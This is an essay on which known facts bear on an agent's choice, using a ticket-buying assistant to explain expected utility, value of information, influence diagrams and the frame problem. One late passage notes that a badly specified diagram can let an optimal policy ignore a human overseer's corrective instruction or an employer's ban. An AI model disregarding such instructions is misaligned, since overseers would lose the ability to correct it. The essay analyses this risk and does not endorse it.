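# Which Known Facts an Agent Should Act On: Decision-Relevance and Practical Reasoning

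## What it means to act on a fact

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. People do it when they order a meal, plan a route to the airport or decide whether to take a job, and software agents do something comparable when they choose what to buy for a user. In *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, Thomason (2016) counts five fields that study it: philosophy, logic, psychology, decision theory (together with game theory) and artificial intelligence. One difficulty they share is that an agent of any sophistication knows many facts, but only a few matter to any one choice. The agent has to find those few and then give them the right role in its reasoning.

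Suppose an assistant agent, software that acts for a user, must buy a train ticket for the user's meeting with a client. A fixed ticket costs 60, and the railway will not change or refund it. A flexible ticket costs 90, and the railway refunds it in full. If the meeting moves to another day, the user will need a new ticket at 90. The user will then have paid 150 in total if the first ticket was fixed, but only 90 if it was flexible, because the railway refunds the first ticket.

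The assistant also knows that the client has asked to move the date and that the user's employer forbids flexible tickets. It knows thousands of other facts that are irrelevant here, such as the colour of the train seats and the capital of Peru.

For any of these facts, we can ask whether the assistant knows it, whether it bears on the choice between the tickets, and whether the assistant should count it as a reason for buying one or the other. These questions are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers. The assistant knows the colour of the seats, which has no bearing on the choice. If the client has already fixed a new date and told nobody, that fact bears heavily on the choice, but the assistant does not know it. The assistant does know about the client's request, which bears on the choice because it makes a second fare more likely. Yet given the employer's ban, it remains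 open whether the assistant may count the possible saving in favour of the flexible ticket.

### Practical and theoretical reasoning

Theoretical reasoning concerns what is the case, such as whether the meeting will move, while practical reasoning concerns what to do, such as which ticket to buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes two ways to understand this difference. The first is that theoretical reasoning explains and predicts, while practical reasoning evaluates actions. The second, which the entry calls arguably better, is that norms apply to both. Theoretical reasoning involves weighing evidence, the considerations that make a claim more likely to be true, and is subject to epistemic norms, which are standards for belief. Practical reasoning involves weighing the considerations that make an action worth doing. An assistant could satisfy every epistemic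 norm, reading the client's message correctly and assigning a sensible probability to a move, and still have to decide which ticket to buy.

Some philosophers hold that practical reasoning ends in a belief about what one ought to do, others that it ends in an intention, and a few that it ends in the action itself. On any of these views, an agent can apparently judge that it ought to do one thing but do another, though some philosophers have doubted this. This is traditionally called akrasia, or weakness of will. The entry's example is a person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should get back to a conference paper.

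The view that reasoning can conclude in action is usually attributed to Aristotle. The premises of his practical syllogism, described in *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, lead to an action, whereas the two premises of an ordinary syllogism lead to a belief. For example, I need a covering, and a coat is a covering, so I need a coat; I ought to make what I need, so I make a coat. The premises are "of the good and of the possible": one kind concerns what is worth having, the other what the circumstances allow. Facts about fares are of the second kind, and they don't lead to a purchase without some premise about the good. Agents also rely on much that they never examine. Aristotle noticed that people skip obvious premises, so someone who thinks that walking is good for man does not dwell on the thought "I am a man".

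Practical reasoning only partly resembles deduction. Thomason discusses an example that the philosopher Anthony Kenny drew from Aristotle. A doctor wants to heal a man. Balancing the man's humours will heal him, heating him will balance his humours, and rubbing him will heat him, so the doctor decides to rub him. This is sensible, but it is not a valid deduction, because a hot bath might have worked just as well. A valid deduction also stays valid when any premise is added, but the doctor's conclusion no longer holds if he learns that the patient has a broken rib. In practical reasoning, then, any fact the agent has not yet considered might overturn the result.

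### Reasons there are, and reasons an agent has

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of or against an action. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone actually acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) shows how one fact can be both, using the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity counts in its favour, and may also be what motivates her. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. That is a motivating reason, but it gives her, as minister, no normative reason for the tax. An assistant's motivating reason can also differ from the normative one in the ticket case. The assistant might buy the fixed ticket because of the employer's rule or because it came first in the search results, and the purchase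 alone isn't enough to tell which.

Most normative reasons are pro tanto, meaning that they have some weight but other reasons may outweigh them. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. What one ought to do all things considered depends on how such reasons compare. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, one ought to keep quiet. If neither reason defeats the other, one may tell the joke, though it is not true that one ought to. For the assistant, the lower price is a pro tanto reason to buy the fixed ticket, and the client's request is a pro tanto reason to buy the flexible one.

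The metaphor of weight has limits. The combined force of several reasons is not always the sum of their separate forces, a reason's force can vary with context, and some reasons may not be comparable at all. Some reasons also seem to exclude others from consideration rather than outweigh them, and the employer's ban may be one of these.

Philosophers disagree about whether a fact that nobody knows can affect what someone ought to do. The encyclopedia entry uses a case from Judith Thomson in which, by freak coincidence, flipping your light switch when you get home will cause a flash next door that badly burns your neighbour. The burn looks like a decisive reason not to flip the switch, but many people resist the conclusion that you ought not to, because you could not have foreseen it. Some philosophers respond that only facts within an agent's epistemic perspective bear on what the agent ought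 to do. Others distinguish what you ought to do relative to all the facts, which is what good advice aims at, from what you ought to do relative to the facts you know, which is closer to what we assess when we praise or blame. This distinction helps with the ticket case, where an assistant that buys the fixed ticket without knowing that the client has secretly changed the date may have made an unlucky purchase without reasoning badly.

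We can distinguish the reasons that exist from the reasons an agent has. In *Having reasons*, Schroeder (2007) argues against the obvious account of how they are connected, which he calls the Factoring Account. On this account, an agent has a reason when the reason exists and the agent is aware of it, much as someone has an opera ticket when the ticket exists and is in their possession. The account fits the case of Ronnie and Freddie well enough. Both love dancing, and there will be dancing at tonight's party, but only Freddie knows this. The dancing is a reason for each of them to go, but only Freddie can go for that reason, and only he is open to criticism if he stays at home without good cause.

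Schroeder adapts a problem case from Bernard Williams. Bernie has asked for a gin and tonic and believes that his glass contains one, but it contains petrol. We would expect him to take a sip, we would find it odd if he felt no inclination to, and if he did sip we would say that he did so for a reason. By these criteria, Bernie has a reason to sip. That reason cannot be that the glass contains gin, because it does not. Nor does it seem to be his belief that it contains gin, since a well-informed friend listing the pros and cons of a sip would not put Bernie's mistake among the pros. Schroeder concludes that there are two separate relations. Objective reasons depend on the facts and subjective reasons on the agent's outlook, and neither is a restricted form of the other.

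False belief creates this problem, and knowledge avoids it because nobody can know what is not so. An agent that acts on a known fact is in Freddie's position. Its reason is usually the fact itself, rather than its belief or record of that fact. In *A Disjunctive Conception of Acting for Reasons*, Hornsby (2007) compares a woman who calls the police because she is being followed with a man who sees a doctor because he believes that he is being followed. The woman's reason concerns the person behind her, while the man's concerns his own belief, which he suspects is a symptom of paranoia. Hornsby thinks cases like the man's are rare. Similarly, the assistant's reason for considering the flexible ticket is that the client asked to move the meeting. The fact that its files contain a record of the request would be a reason for something else, such as checking the files if the record looked wrong.

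Knowing a fact may not be enough to have it as a reason. Silva (2023), in *Awareness and the Possession of Reasons*, discusses a case from Errol Lord. Lois is about to eat when the waiter tells her that her fish contains salmonella. She eats it anyway, because a renowned food scientist once told her that salmonella is harmless to humans. She knows that the fish contains salmonella but does not see how this bears on whether to eat it. Silva adopts a definition on which an agent possesses a fact as a reason for a response if and only if the agent is in a position to be aware of the fact and can reliably use it as a reason for that response.

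Both halves are open to dispute. Some philosophers require knowledge where Silva requires only potential awareness, and whether an agent should act only on what it knows is a separate debate. The requirement that the agent be able to use the fact faces a moral objection. Ancient slaveholders may have been unable to treat the suffering of slaves as a reason to stop, and it would be perverse if that inability freed them from the reason. Silva lists several replies and is willing to give up the requirement if none of them works. Lois's failure is real whatever one calls it, and an assistant that knows of the client's request but never connects a moved meeting with a second fare fails in the same way.

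### What "knows" can mean for a software agent

These accounts were made for people. Saying that a software agent "knows that the client asked to move the meeting" could mean several things. The fact may be stored in a database or in a language model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It may be retrievable with a suitable query. It may be in the working context, the text that the model processes as it makes the choice. Or the agent may have stated it.

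A model can store a fact without being able to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) examined 4 million responses from 13 language models and found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts on its benchmark but often failed to recall them. Letting a model reason before it answered corrected a substantial fraction of these failures. Retrieval also depends on the task. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) reports that facts a model acquires on one task during training frequently fail to emerge on others, and that different tasks requiring the same fact rely on different sets of parameters. If so, an assistant that gives a fact correctly in a quiz might not retrieve it while buying a ticket.

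*KScope* (2025) compares what a model answers from its parameters alone with what it answers when given a supporting text, and grades the model's knowledge in each case as consistent, conflicting or absent. Across nine models and four datasets, the share of answers that were both consistent and correct rose when the models had the text.

The ticket case requires only that the client really made the request and that the assistant can retrieve it when it chooses. It does not depend on whether machines have knowledge in the philosopher's sense, which none of this settles.

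### Decision tables and expected utility

Decision theory offers a compact way to lay out such a choice. A decision table has a row for each option and a column for each state of the world, meaning a way things might be that affects the results and that the agent does not control. Each cell holds the outcome of one option in one state. For the tickets, with the total cost to the user as the outcome, it looks like this:

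| | Meeting stays | Meeting moves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ticket | 60 | 150 |
| Flexible ticket | 90 | 90 |

If the assistant knew which column was true, it could take the cheaper ticket in that column. It doesn't know, so it needs a way to combine the columns. The standard way is expected utility, which *Decision Problems*, the opening chapter of Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), explains with a choice between walking and taking a bus to an appointment. Walking gets you there a little late whatever the traffic. The bus gets you there early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic. Utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome. Suppose arriving early by bus has a utility of 3, arriving very late by bus 0, and walking 1. If heavy and light traffic are equally likely, the bus has an expected utility of (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 0) = 1.5 and walking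 has 1, so you should take the bus. If the probability of heavy traffic is above two-thirds, walking is better.

In general, to find the expected utility of an option, the agent multiplies the utility of its outcome in each state by the probability of that state, and adds up the results:

E(option) = U(C₁)·P(S₁) + … + U(Cₙ)·P(Sₙ)

Here S₁ to Sₙ are the states, exactly one of which is actual, and C₁ to Cₙ are the option's outcomes in them. According to the theory, an agent should choose an option with the highest sum. Applying the same arithmetic to the fares gives the probability of a move at which the flexible ticket becomes the better buy.

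The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a way to measure utilities, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose you like Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Set Cardiff's utility at 1 and Amsterdam's at 0. Then take a lottery that sends you to one or the other, and adjust the odds until you are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three-quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales, and the numbers cannot be used to compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

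As the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, this is a minimal account of rationality. It specifies how an agent should combine its probabilities and values, but not which desires are appropriate or which beliefs are reasonable. The employer's ban shows this limitation. It appears nowhere in the table of costs, and expected utility theory doesn't determine which of two ways to account for it is right. One could enter the ban as a penalty, an extra cost in both cells of the flexible row, in which case a high enough chance of a move might still justify the flexible ticket. Or one could strike out the row, which would rule out the flexible ticket however likely a move was.

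## When a fact makes a difference to a choice

Once the assistant has a probability q that the meeting will move, it can work out which ticket is cheaper on average. The fixed ticket has an expected cost of 60 + 90q, and the flexible one costs 90. These are equal when q is one third, so the fixed ticket is cheaper on average if q is lower and the flexible one is cheaper if q is higher.

Suppose that one in five of the user's meetings moves, so q is 0.2. The fixed ticket then has an expected cost of 78, and the assistant should buy it. But the assistant also knows that the client has asked to change the date. If this raises q to 0.7, the fixed ticket's expected cost rises to 123, and the flexible ticket is best. These calculations still leave out the employer's ban.

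In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley call a choice p-dependent, for any proposition p, if and only if the best option given that p is true differs from the best option given that p is false. Suppose p is the claim that the client asked to move the meeting. If p is true, the flexible ticket is best. If p is false, q is below 0.2, because the figure of 0.2 covers both clients who ask and those who don't, so the fixed ticket is best and the choice is p-dependent. The choice doesn't depend on the colour of the train seats, since that doesn't affect which ticket is best.

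Hawthorne and Stanley defend a principle about when an agent may treat what it knows as a reason for acting. They need the definition because the principle would be odd if it covered facts with no bearing on the choice. They accept that the definition includes some very general facts, even the existence of an external world, which people seldom notice as reasons. In the ticket case, the choice depends on the railway actually paying refunds, though few buyers would list that among their reasons. If it did not pay them, the flexible ticket would cost 153 in expectation at q = 0.7, and the fixed ticket would be best.

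### The value of information

A choice either is p-dependent or is not, so p-dependence does not measure how much is at stake. The usual measure is the value of information. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) takes its definition from a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. A variable's value of information is the highest expected utility the agent can attain if it observes the variable before choosing, minus the highest it can attain if it does not.

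If the assistant could find out for certain whether the meeting will move, it would buy the fixed ticket for 60 when the meeting stays and the flexible one for 90 when it moves. At q = 0.2, its expected cost would be (0.8 × 60) + (0.2 × 90) = 66. Without the information, the lowest expected cost is 78, so the information is worth 12. At q = 0.7, the expected cost is (0.3 × 60) + (0.7 × 90) = 81 with the information and 90 without it, so the information is worth 9. Its value peaks at 20 when q is one third, where the two tickets have the same expected cost without the information.

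These figures treat every unit of money as equally important. In *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, Poh and Horvitz define the value of perfect information as the most a decision maker would pay for it, and note that this generally equals the difference in expected utility only for a risk-neutral decision maker. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) measures the gain as a ratio instead, and discusses a buyer who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one. The two desirable outcomes, buying a good car and declining a bad one, require different actions from this buyer, and perfect information has a value of 2 on this measure.

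The value of information cannot be negative in the ticket case, and in 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved much more generally that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains the puzzle Good was trying to solve. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had imagined someone betting on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact and many others. The puzzle is why the bettor should prefer the probability based on more evidence, since each is correct relative to its own evidence.

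Good's answer was that the bettor can expect to do better with it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out the proof in a few steps. Suppose that an agent can either choose an act A now, or first learn which of several answers E is true and then choose. Write EU(A | E) for the expected utility of A once the agent has learned E, and P(E) for the probability of each answer. The expected utilities of the two courses are:

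Choosing now: max over A of [ Σ P(E) · EU(A | E) ]

Learning first: Σ P(E) · [ max over A of EU(A | E) ]

An agent that chooses now has to settle on one act for all the answers, while an agent that learns first can pick the best act for each answer, which may be the same act every time. The sum for learning first is therefore at least as large as the sum for choosing now. According to *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value* (1997), it is strictly larger exactly when at least one possible answer could change the agent's choice.

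Others had reached the idea before Good. Frank Ramsey proved a version of the theorem in a manuscript from the 1920s, and Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) later extended Good's result to evidence that changes the probability of a claim without making it certain, such as a client's email that is hard to interpret.

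In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms makes explicit several assumptions that the proof relies on. The information must be free, and gathering it must not change the situation. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed, but lights it to make sure it is dry, so it can't be used later. The agent must also be certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly and then choose the best act. A compulsive loser might revise them perfectly but then pick the worst act available, and would gain nothing from learning more.

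Schwarz argues that the theorem can fail even for an agent that reasons well. Someone who prefers a crime novel to a biography, because of the suspense, has good reason not to read a plot summary before choosing between them. In another of his cases, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you will take if you have no evidence about them, and has put a dollar in that one. You can expect to get the dollar if you just choose. But someone offers you a note naming the box with the dollar, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. If you read it you will take the box it names, and your expected payoff drops to 90 cents. (The calculation assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about.)

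These cases work because learning the fact itself makes the outcome worse, or because somebody has arranged the outcomes around what an uninformed person would do. Neither is true of the tickets, since reading the client's email doesn't change the fares or the date of the meeting. In that case, the assumption about the agent is the most likely to fail, because a real assistant might read the email and still buy the wrong ticket.

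### The cost of ignoring a known fact

The value of information measures how much an agent that doesn't yet have an answer can expect to gain from learning it, averaged over the answers it might get. By this measure, a fact the agent already knows is worth nothing, because the agent gains nothing by learning it again. But the agent can still lose a good deal by failing to use that fact.

A similar worry came up about Good's theorem, which shows only that an agent should gather new evidence when it is free. Ayer's puzzle was about evidence the bettor already has. Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence requires an agent to use all the evidence it has, which Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, describes as conditionalising its degrees of belief on the whole. According to Torsell, Good replied that the evidence one has can be thought of as a record. Consulting the record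 is then an observation, and the theorem justifies it as long as the cost is negligible.

The reply works for an assistant whose facts are in an inbox. Suppose that 20% of clients ask to move a meeting, and that 70% of those meetings do move. For the overall rate to be 20%, 7.5% of the other clients' meetings must move. The assistant can calculate the value of checking the inbox before it does so. There is a 20% chance that it will find a request and buy the flexible ticket for 90, and an 80% chance that it will find none and buy the fixed ticket, at an expected cost of 66.75. The average is 71.4, which is 6.6 less than the 78 it would expect to pay without checking.

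But once the assistant has read the request, 6.6 is no longer the right figure. The assistant is now in the one case in five where looking changes what it should buy. If it ignores the request, it will buy a fixed ticket at an expected cost of 123 instead of a flexible one for 90, an expected loss of 33.

In general, let e be a fact that the agent knows, let A₀ be the option that it would choose without e, and let A₁ be the best option given e. Then:

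Cost of ignoring e = EU(A₁ | e) − EU(A₀ | e)

Both terms take e into account, because the choice made without e is judged by everything the agent knows. The loss from ignoring e is never negative, and it is zero when the agent would have chosen a best option anyway. The value of information is the average loss from ignoring the answers the agent might receive, weighted by their probabilities. In the inbox example, the average is (0.2 × 33) + (0.8 × 0) = 6.6.

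As the zero in that sum shows, the cost of ignoring a fact can be zero even when the choice is p-dependent. If the inbox contains no request, the choice still depends on whether the client asked, because a request would have made the flexible ticket best. But the assistant loses nothing by ignoring the absence of a request, since it would have bought the fixed ticket anyway.

A fact's value can also be measured after the outcome is known. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) defines the value of a set of data as the reduction in loss from acting on it, given the true state of the world. An assistant that heeded the request has saved the user 60 if the meeting moves and cost the user 30 if it doesn't. With a 0.7 chance of a move, the expected saving is (0.7 × 60) − (0.3 × 30) = 33, the same figure as before. The flexible ticket will therefore turn out to be the worse choice three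 times in ten, but this is no evidence that the assistant should have ignored the client.

### How other facts change a fact's relevance

Each of these measures depends on other facts as well as the one being measured. Suppose the assistant learns that the railway now exchanges fixed tickets free of charge. A fixed ticket then costs 60 whether or not the meeting moves, so it is the better buy at every value of q. The client has still asked to change the date, and the meeting is still likely to move, but the request no longer affects the choice, and the cost of ignoring it is zero.

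Facts can also matter together when they don't matter separately. Hawthorne and Stanley describe a choice between two acts, A and B. B carries no risk of a fine. Anyone who does A pays a fine of 10 pounds to one authority if law x is in force, and 10 pounds to another if law y is in force. The agent is 0.9 confident that x is in force, 0.9 confident that y is, and 0.8 confident that both are. Hawthorne and Stanley use the case against a rival account of how knowledge relates to action. They say only that suitable utilities are easy to find, so suppose that A is worth 19 pounds more than B before any fines.

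| What the agent takes as given | Expected fines for A | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Neither law | 18.00 | A |
| Law x only | 18.89 | A |
| Law y only | 18.89 | A |
| Both laws | 20.00 | B |

Learning that x is in force does not reverse the choice, and neither does learning that y is, but learning both does. The choice also isn't x-dependent by Hawthorne and Stanley's definition. With these probabilities at least one law must be in force, so if x is not, the agent pays exactly one fine and A is still better. The same goes for y. An agent that checked its facts one at a time, each against its original uncertainty, would conclude that neither law mattered and would do A.

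But once the agent knows that x is in force, the choice does depend on y. An agent that knows about both laws but ignores just one will do A and lose a pound. If it ignores both, it still loses only one pound, so the losses from ignoring several facts need not add up. This makes it hard to rank facts by importance in advance, and searching through combinations of facts takes far more work than searching through single ones.

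A fact that does not change the choice may still be a reason. Hawthorne and Stanley add in a footnote that p may count in favour of an act even when other reasons outweigh it so heavily that the agent's preference does not depend on p. Suppose this client often asks for changes but rarely insists, so that the request raises q only from 0.2 to 0.3. The fixed ticket now costs 87 in expectation and is still the better buy, but its advantage has shrunk from 12 to 3. The request counts in favour of the flexible ticket, though not enough to make it the better buy. An assistant would do well to mention the request when explaining its purchase to the user, and to remember it, because one more small reason on the same side might change the choice.

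### Influence diagrams

The calculations so far need probabilities and utilities that an agent often lacks, but the structure of a problem is sometimes enough to show that a fact makes no difference to the choice. An influence diagram represents that structure as a network of nodes and arrows (Shachter 1999, *Efficient Value of Information Computation*). Chance nodes stand for uncertain variables, decision nodes for choices, and value nodes for utilities, which are usually added to give the total utility. An arrow into a chance node or a value node means that the variable or utility depends on the node where the arrow starts. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes the variable where the arrow starts before deciding.

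*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives a simple example. A player wins 1 for correctly calling a coin toss. A player who sees the coin can always win, while a player who doesn't wins half the time, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5. If the prize instead depended only on what the player says, seeing the coin would be worthless, and one could tell this without knowing the size of the prize or the bias of the coin.

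The general idea is that of a nonrequisite observation. An observation X is nonrequisite for a decision D if X is independent of every utility that D can affect, given D itself and the agent's other observations. In symbols:

X ⊥ U(D) | Fa(D) \ {X}

Here U(D) is the set of value nodes downstream of the decision D, and Fa(D) contains D and everything the agent observes when it makes that decision. The last part of the formula removes X from Fa(D).

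A mechanical test called d-separation can check for this independence. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) sets out the rules. The test covers every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. If a path runs through an intermediate cause or a common cause, observing that variable blocks the path. A path through a common effect is blocked unless the agent observes the effect or something further downstream of it. For example, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and normally neither is evidence about the other. But if you know that the alarm went off, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. When every path is blocked, the two variables are independent, whatever the probabilities in the model.

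Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat. The right number depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot measure directly. It has a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance based on the step count alone. The step count is requisite because it is evidence of physical activity. The distance estimate is also evidence of activity, but it adds nothing to the step count, so it is nonrequisite.

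#### Removing the observations that cannot matter

When an agent makes several decisions, what it needs to know for one can depend on what it does about another. Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, handle this with an algorithm that starts at the last decision and works backwards, removing the arrows from nonrequisite observations at each decision.

To see why the order matters, give the assistant a second task. After buying the ticket it must decide, on the morning of the trip, whether to remind the user to take an umbrella. The diagram has these arrows:

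- Client's request → meeting moves → ticket cost
- Ticket → ticket cost
- Forecast → rain → comfort
- Umbrella → comfort

When the assistant buys the ticket, it observes the client's request and the weather forecast. On the morning of the trip, it remembers both and which ticket it bought, and it can also see whether it is raining.

| Decision | Utility it can affect | Observation | Independent of that utility, given the rest? | Arrow |
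|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Comfort | Ticket | Yes | Remove |
| Umbrella | Comfort | Client's request | Yes | Remove |
| Umbrella | Comfort | Forecast | Yes, because it is evidence about comfort only through the rain | Remove |
| Umbrella | Comfort | Rain | No | Keep |
| Ticket | Ticket cost | Forecast | Yes | Remove |
| Ticket | Ticket cost | Client's request | No | Keep |

If the algorithm had started with the ticket, it would have kept the forecast. In the original diagram, the assistant remembers the ticket when it decides about the umbrella, so a path runs from the ticket through the umbrella to the user's comfort. Comfort then counts as something the ticket can affect, and the forecast is evidence about comfort. When the algorithm removes the arrow from the ticket to the umbrella, the path disappears and the forecast becomes nonrequisite for the ticket too.

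The algorithm is fast, with a running time proportional to the number of decisions multiplied by the size of the graph. Ignoring an observation can leave far fewer policies to compare, because each observation multiplies the number an agent might follow. In the coin game, a player who sees the coin has four fixed rules to choose from, such as "say what you see" or "always say heads", and ignoring the coin leaves two.

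The diagram can also sometimes rank two observations that both matter. Poh and Horvitz prove that if Y is independent of the utility given X, and the decision affects neither X nor Y, then perfect information about Y is worth no more than perfect information about X. The client's request affects the cost of the ticket only through whether the meeting moves. So before the assistant opens the inbox, learning whether there is a request cannot be worth more than learning whether the meeting will move. The earlier figures of 6.6 and 12 are consistent with this.

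#### How far the test is reliable

For soluble diagrams, Nilsson and Lauritzen's method is sound, meaning that any strategy that is optimal after the removals is also optimal for the original problem. A diagram is soluble if the decisions have an order in which the agent can always find the best rule for one decision without knowing what rules it followed at earlier ones. Carey and colleagues put this more simply as the requirement that earlier decisions and observations hold no information that is both relevant to a later decision and unavailable when the agent makes it. An agent that remembers everything always meets this condition, but one that forgets unimportant things can meet it too.

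Nilsson and Lauritzen describe a pig breeder whose situation does not meet this condition. Each month, a vet gives every pig an unreliable test for a disease and decides whether to treat the pig. The breeder keeps no individual records, so each decision relies on the latest result alone. Last month's result would still be evidence about the pig's health, and so would the rule the vet followed last month, because a treated pig is more likely to be healthy.

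A sound method may still keep observations that it could safely remove. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved in 2022 that this method does not do so for soluble diagrams, at least for observations of chance variables. If the method keeps such an observation, some choice of probabilities and utilities gives the observation a positive value, so no other test based only on the graph could safely remove it.

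Van Merwijk and colleagues prove this by constructing the numbers. With one decision, the construction is a version of the coin game, in which the agent earns the full reward only if its act matches a hidden bit that the observation helps to reveal. With two decisions, the agent could wait to match the bit if it sees it again later, so the first decision would not need the observation. To prevent this, they add a reward that the agent earns at the later decision only by faithfully passing on information that the earlier decision selected, which means the earlier decision must also be correct.

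The theorem does not cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions, and in that case the test can keep observations the agent doesn't need. Suppose two consecutive decisions directly determine a reward. The test keeps the first decision as an observation for the second, but the agent can settle both in advance, so it gains nothing from observing the first.

There are only partial results for insoluble diagrams. Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published a stronger criterion in 2020, which can also identify past decisions that an agent may safely forget, but nobody has shown that it identifies every observation that the graph alone could rule out. Carey and colleagues proved that one of its conditions is necessary. If that condition fails throughout a diagram and every observation passes the basic tests from the single-decision case, any observation in the diagram can be valuable for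 some choice of numbers. In one of their examples, the first decision is made after observing a coin, and the second after observing only the first decision. The reward depends on whether the second decision matches the coin, so observing the first decision helps if that decision reveals the result. Earlier criteria could not settle whether this observation was needed, but it raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1. It is still unknown whether the criterion's other conditions are necessary.

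#### What the diagram has to get right

All these guarantees depend on the diagram being right. An observation that survives the test can matter under some probabilities and costs, but may not under the actual ones. If the railway exchanges fixed tickets for free, the cost no longer depends on whether the meeting moves, and deleting the arrow between them makes the client's request nonrequisite. If the designer leaves the arrow in place, the assistant does a little unnecessary work but still buys the right ticket. A missing arrow can do more harm. If the designer forgets to connect the client's request with the chance of a move, the algorithm will remove the request, and an assistant that relies on the result will expose the user to the loss of 33.

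Someone also has to choose the diagram's value nodes. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for constructing influence diagrams automatically, but it requires a causal graph and a list of the variables that contribute value of their own. If the list omits the user's comfort, even the rain becomes nonrequisite for the decision about the umbrella.

Carey and colleagues mention a case where such an omission would be serious, in which one of the variables is a corrective instruction from a human overseer. If no observation that carries the instruction to the agent has any value for its decisions, some optimal policy ignores the instruction. The same can happen to the employer's ban in the ticket case. The ban doesn't affect what the user pays, so if the diagram's only value node is the cost of the ticket, the algorithm removes the ban from the facts that the assistant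 needs to consider.

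## Why relevant facts are hard to find

An algorithm can remove irrelevant observations from an influence diagram, but somebody must first decide which variables to include. The ticket diagram included the client's request, the weather and an umbrella, but left out thousands of other things the assistant knows. Artificial intelligence researchers first encountered a related problem as a technical one in logic. Philosophers then broadened it into the question of how any agent finds the knowledge it needs.

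### The logical frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. They wanted to prove, in formal logic, that someone who looks up a number in the telephone book and dials it will end up talking to the person at the other end. The proof failed because nothing in their premises implied that the caller would still have a telephone after consulting the book. They could add that premise, but every action leaves almost everything unchanged, and each unchanged thing seemed to need its own premise.

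The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with the rules that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they do not rule out that moving an object changes its colour. The obvious remedy is to add frame axioms, which state what an action does not change. The two needed here are that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting an object does not change its position.

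The number of frame axioms grows quickly as actions and properties are added. Suppose an assistant has 10 actions and describes its world with 50 properties, and each action changes two of them. Only 20 of the 500 pairs of an action and a property involve a change, so the assistant needs 480 frame axioms to state what stays the same. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, it needs 99,800.

Raymond Reiter's solution was to write one axiom for each property instead of one for each pair. A successor-state axiom covers everything that can make a property true or false:

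Property holds after action a ⇔ a makes it true, or it held before and a does not make it false

For example, the user has a ticket after an action if and only if the action was buying one, or the user already had one and the action was not returning it. This axiom doesn't need to mention reading an email or checking the weather, because neither affects whether the user has a ticket. The larger domain now needs 1,000 axioms, though each is correct only if it covers every action that affects its property.

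Another solution is default persistence, the assumption that an action doesn't change a property unless there is evidence that it does. For example, an agent can assume that moving an object won't change its color, but it has to withdraw that conclusion if it learns that the object was moved into a pot of paint. Classical logic can't express such a default, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed nonmonotonic logics, which allow this.

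Some early versions went wrong in simple cases. In the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. We expect the gun to stay loaded and the man to die. But a naive default equally allows a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives, because each story contains one change after the loading. Later logics avoid this result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

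### Dennett's robots

An agent could have a perfect set of successor-state axioms and still not know which of its facts to think about. Dennett explains why in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots.

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but does not realise that the bomb will come out with the battery. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their next robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. The bomb explodes while R2D1 is still outside the room, adding to its list of implications to ignore.

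An assistant could fail in the same ways. Like R1, it might know about the client's request but overlook the second fare. Or it might spend so long considering irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the seats and the capital of Peru, that the train sells out.

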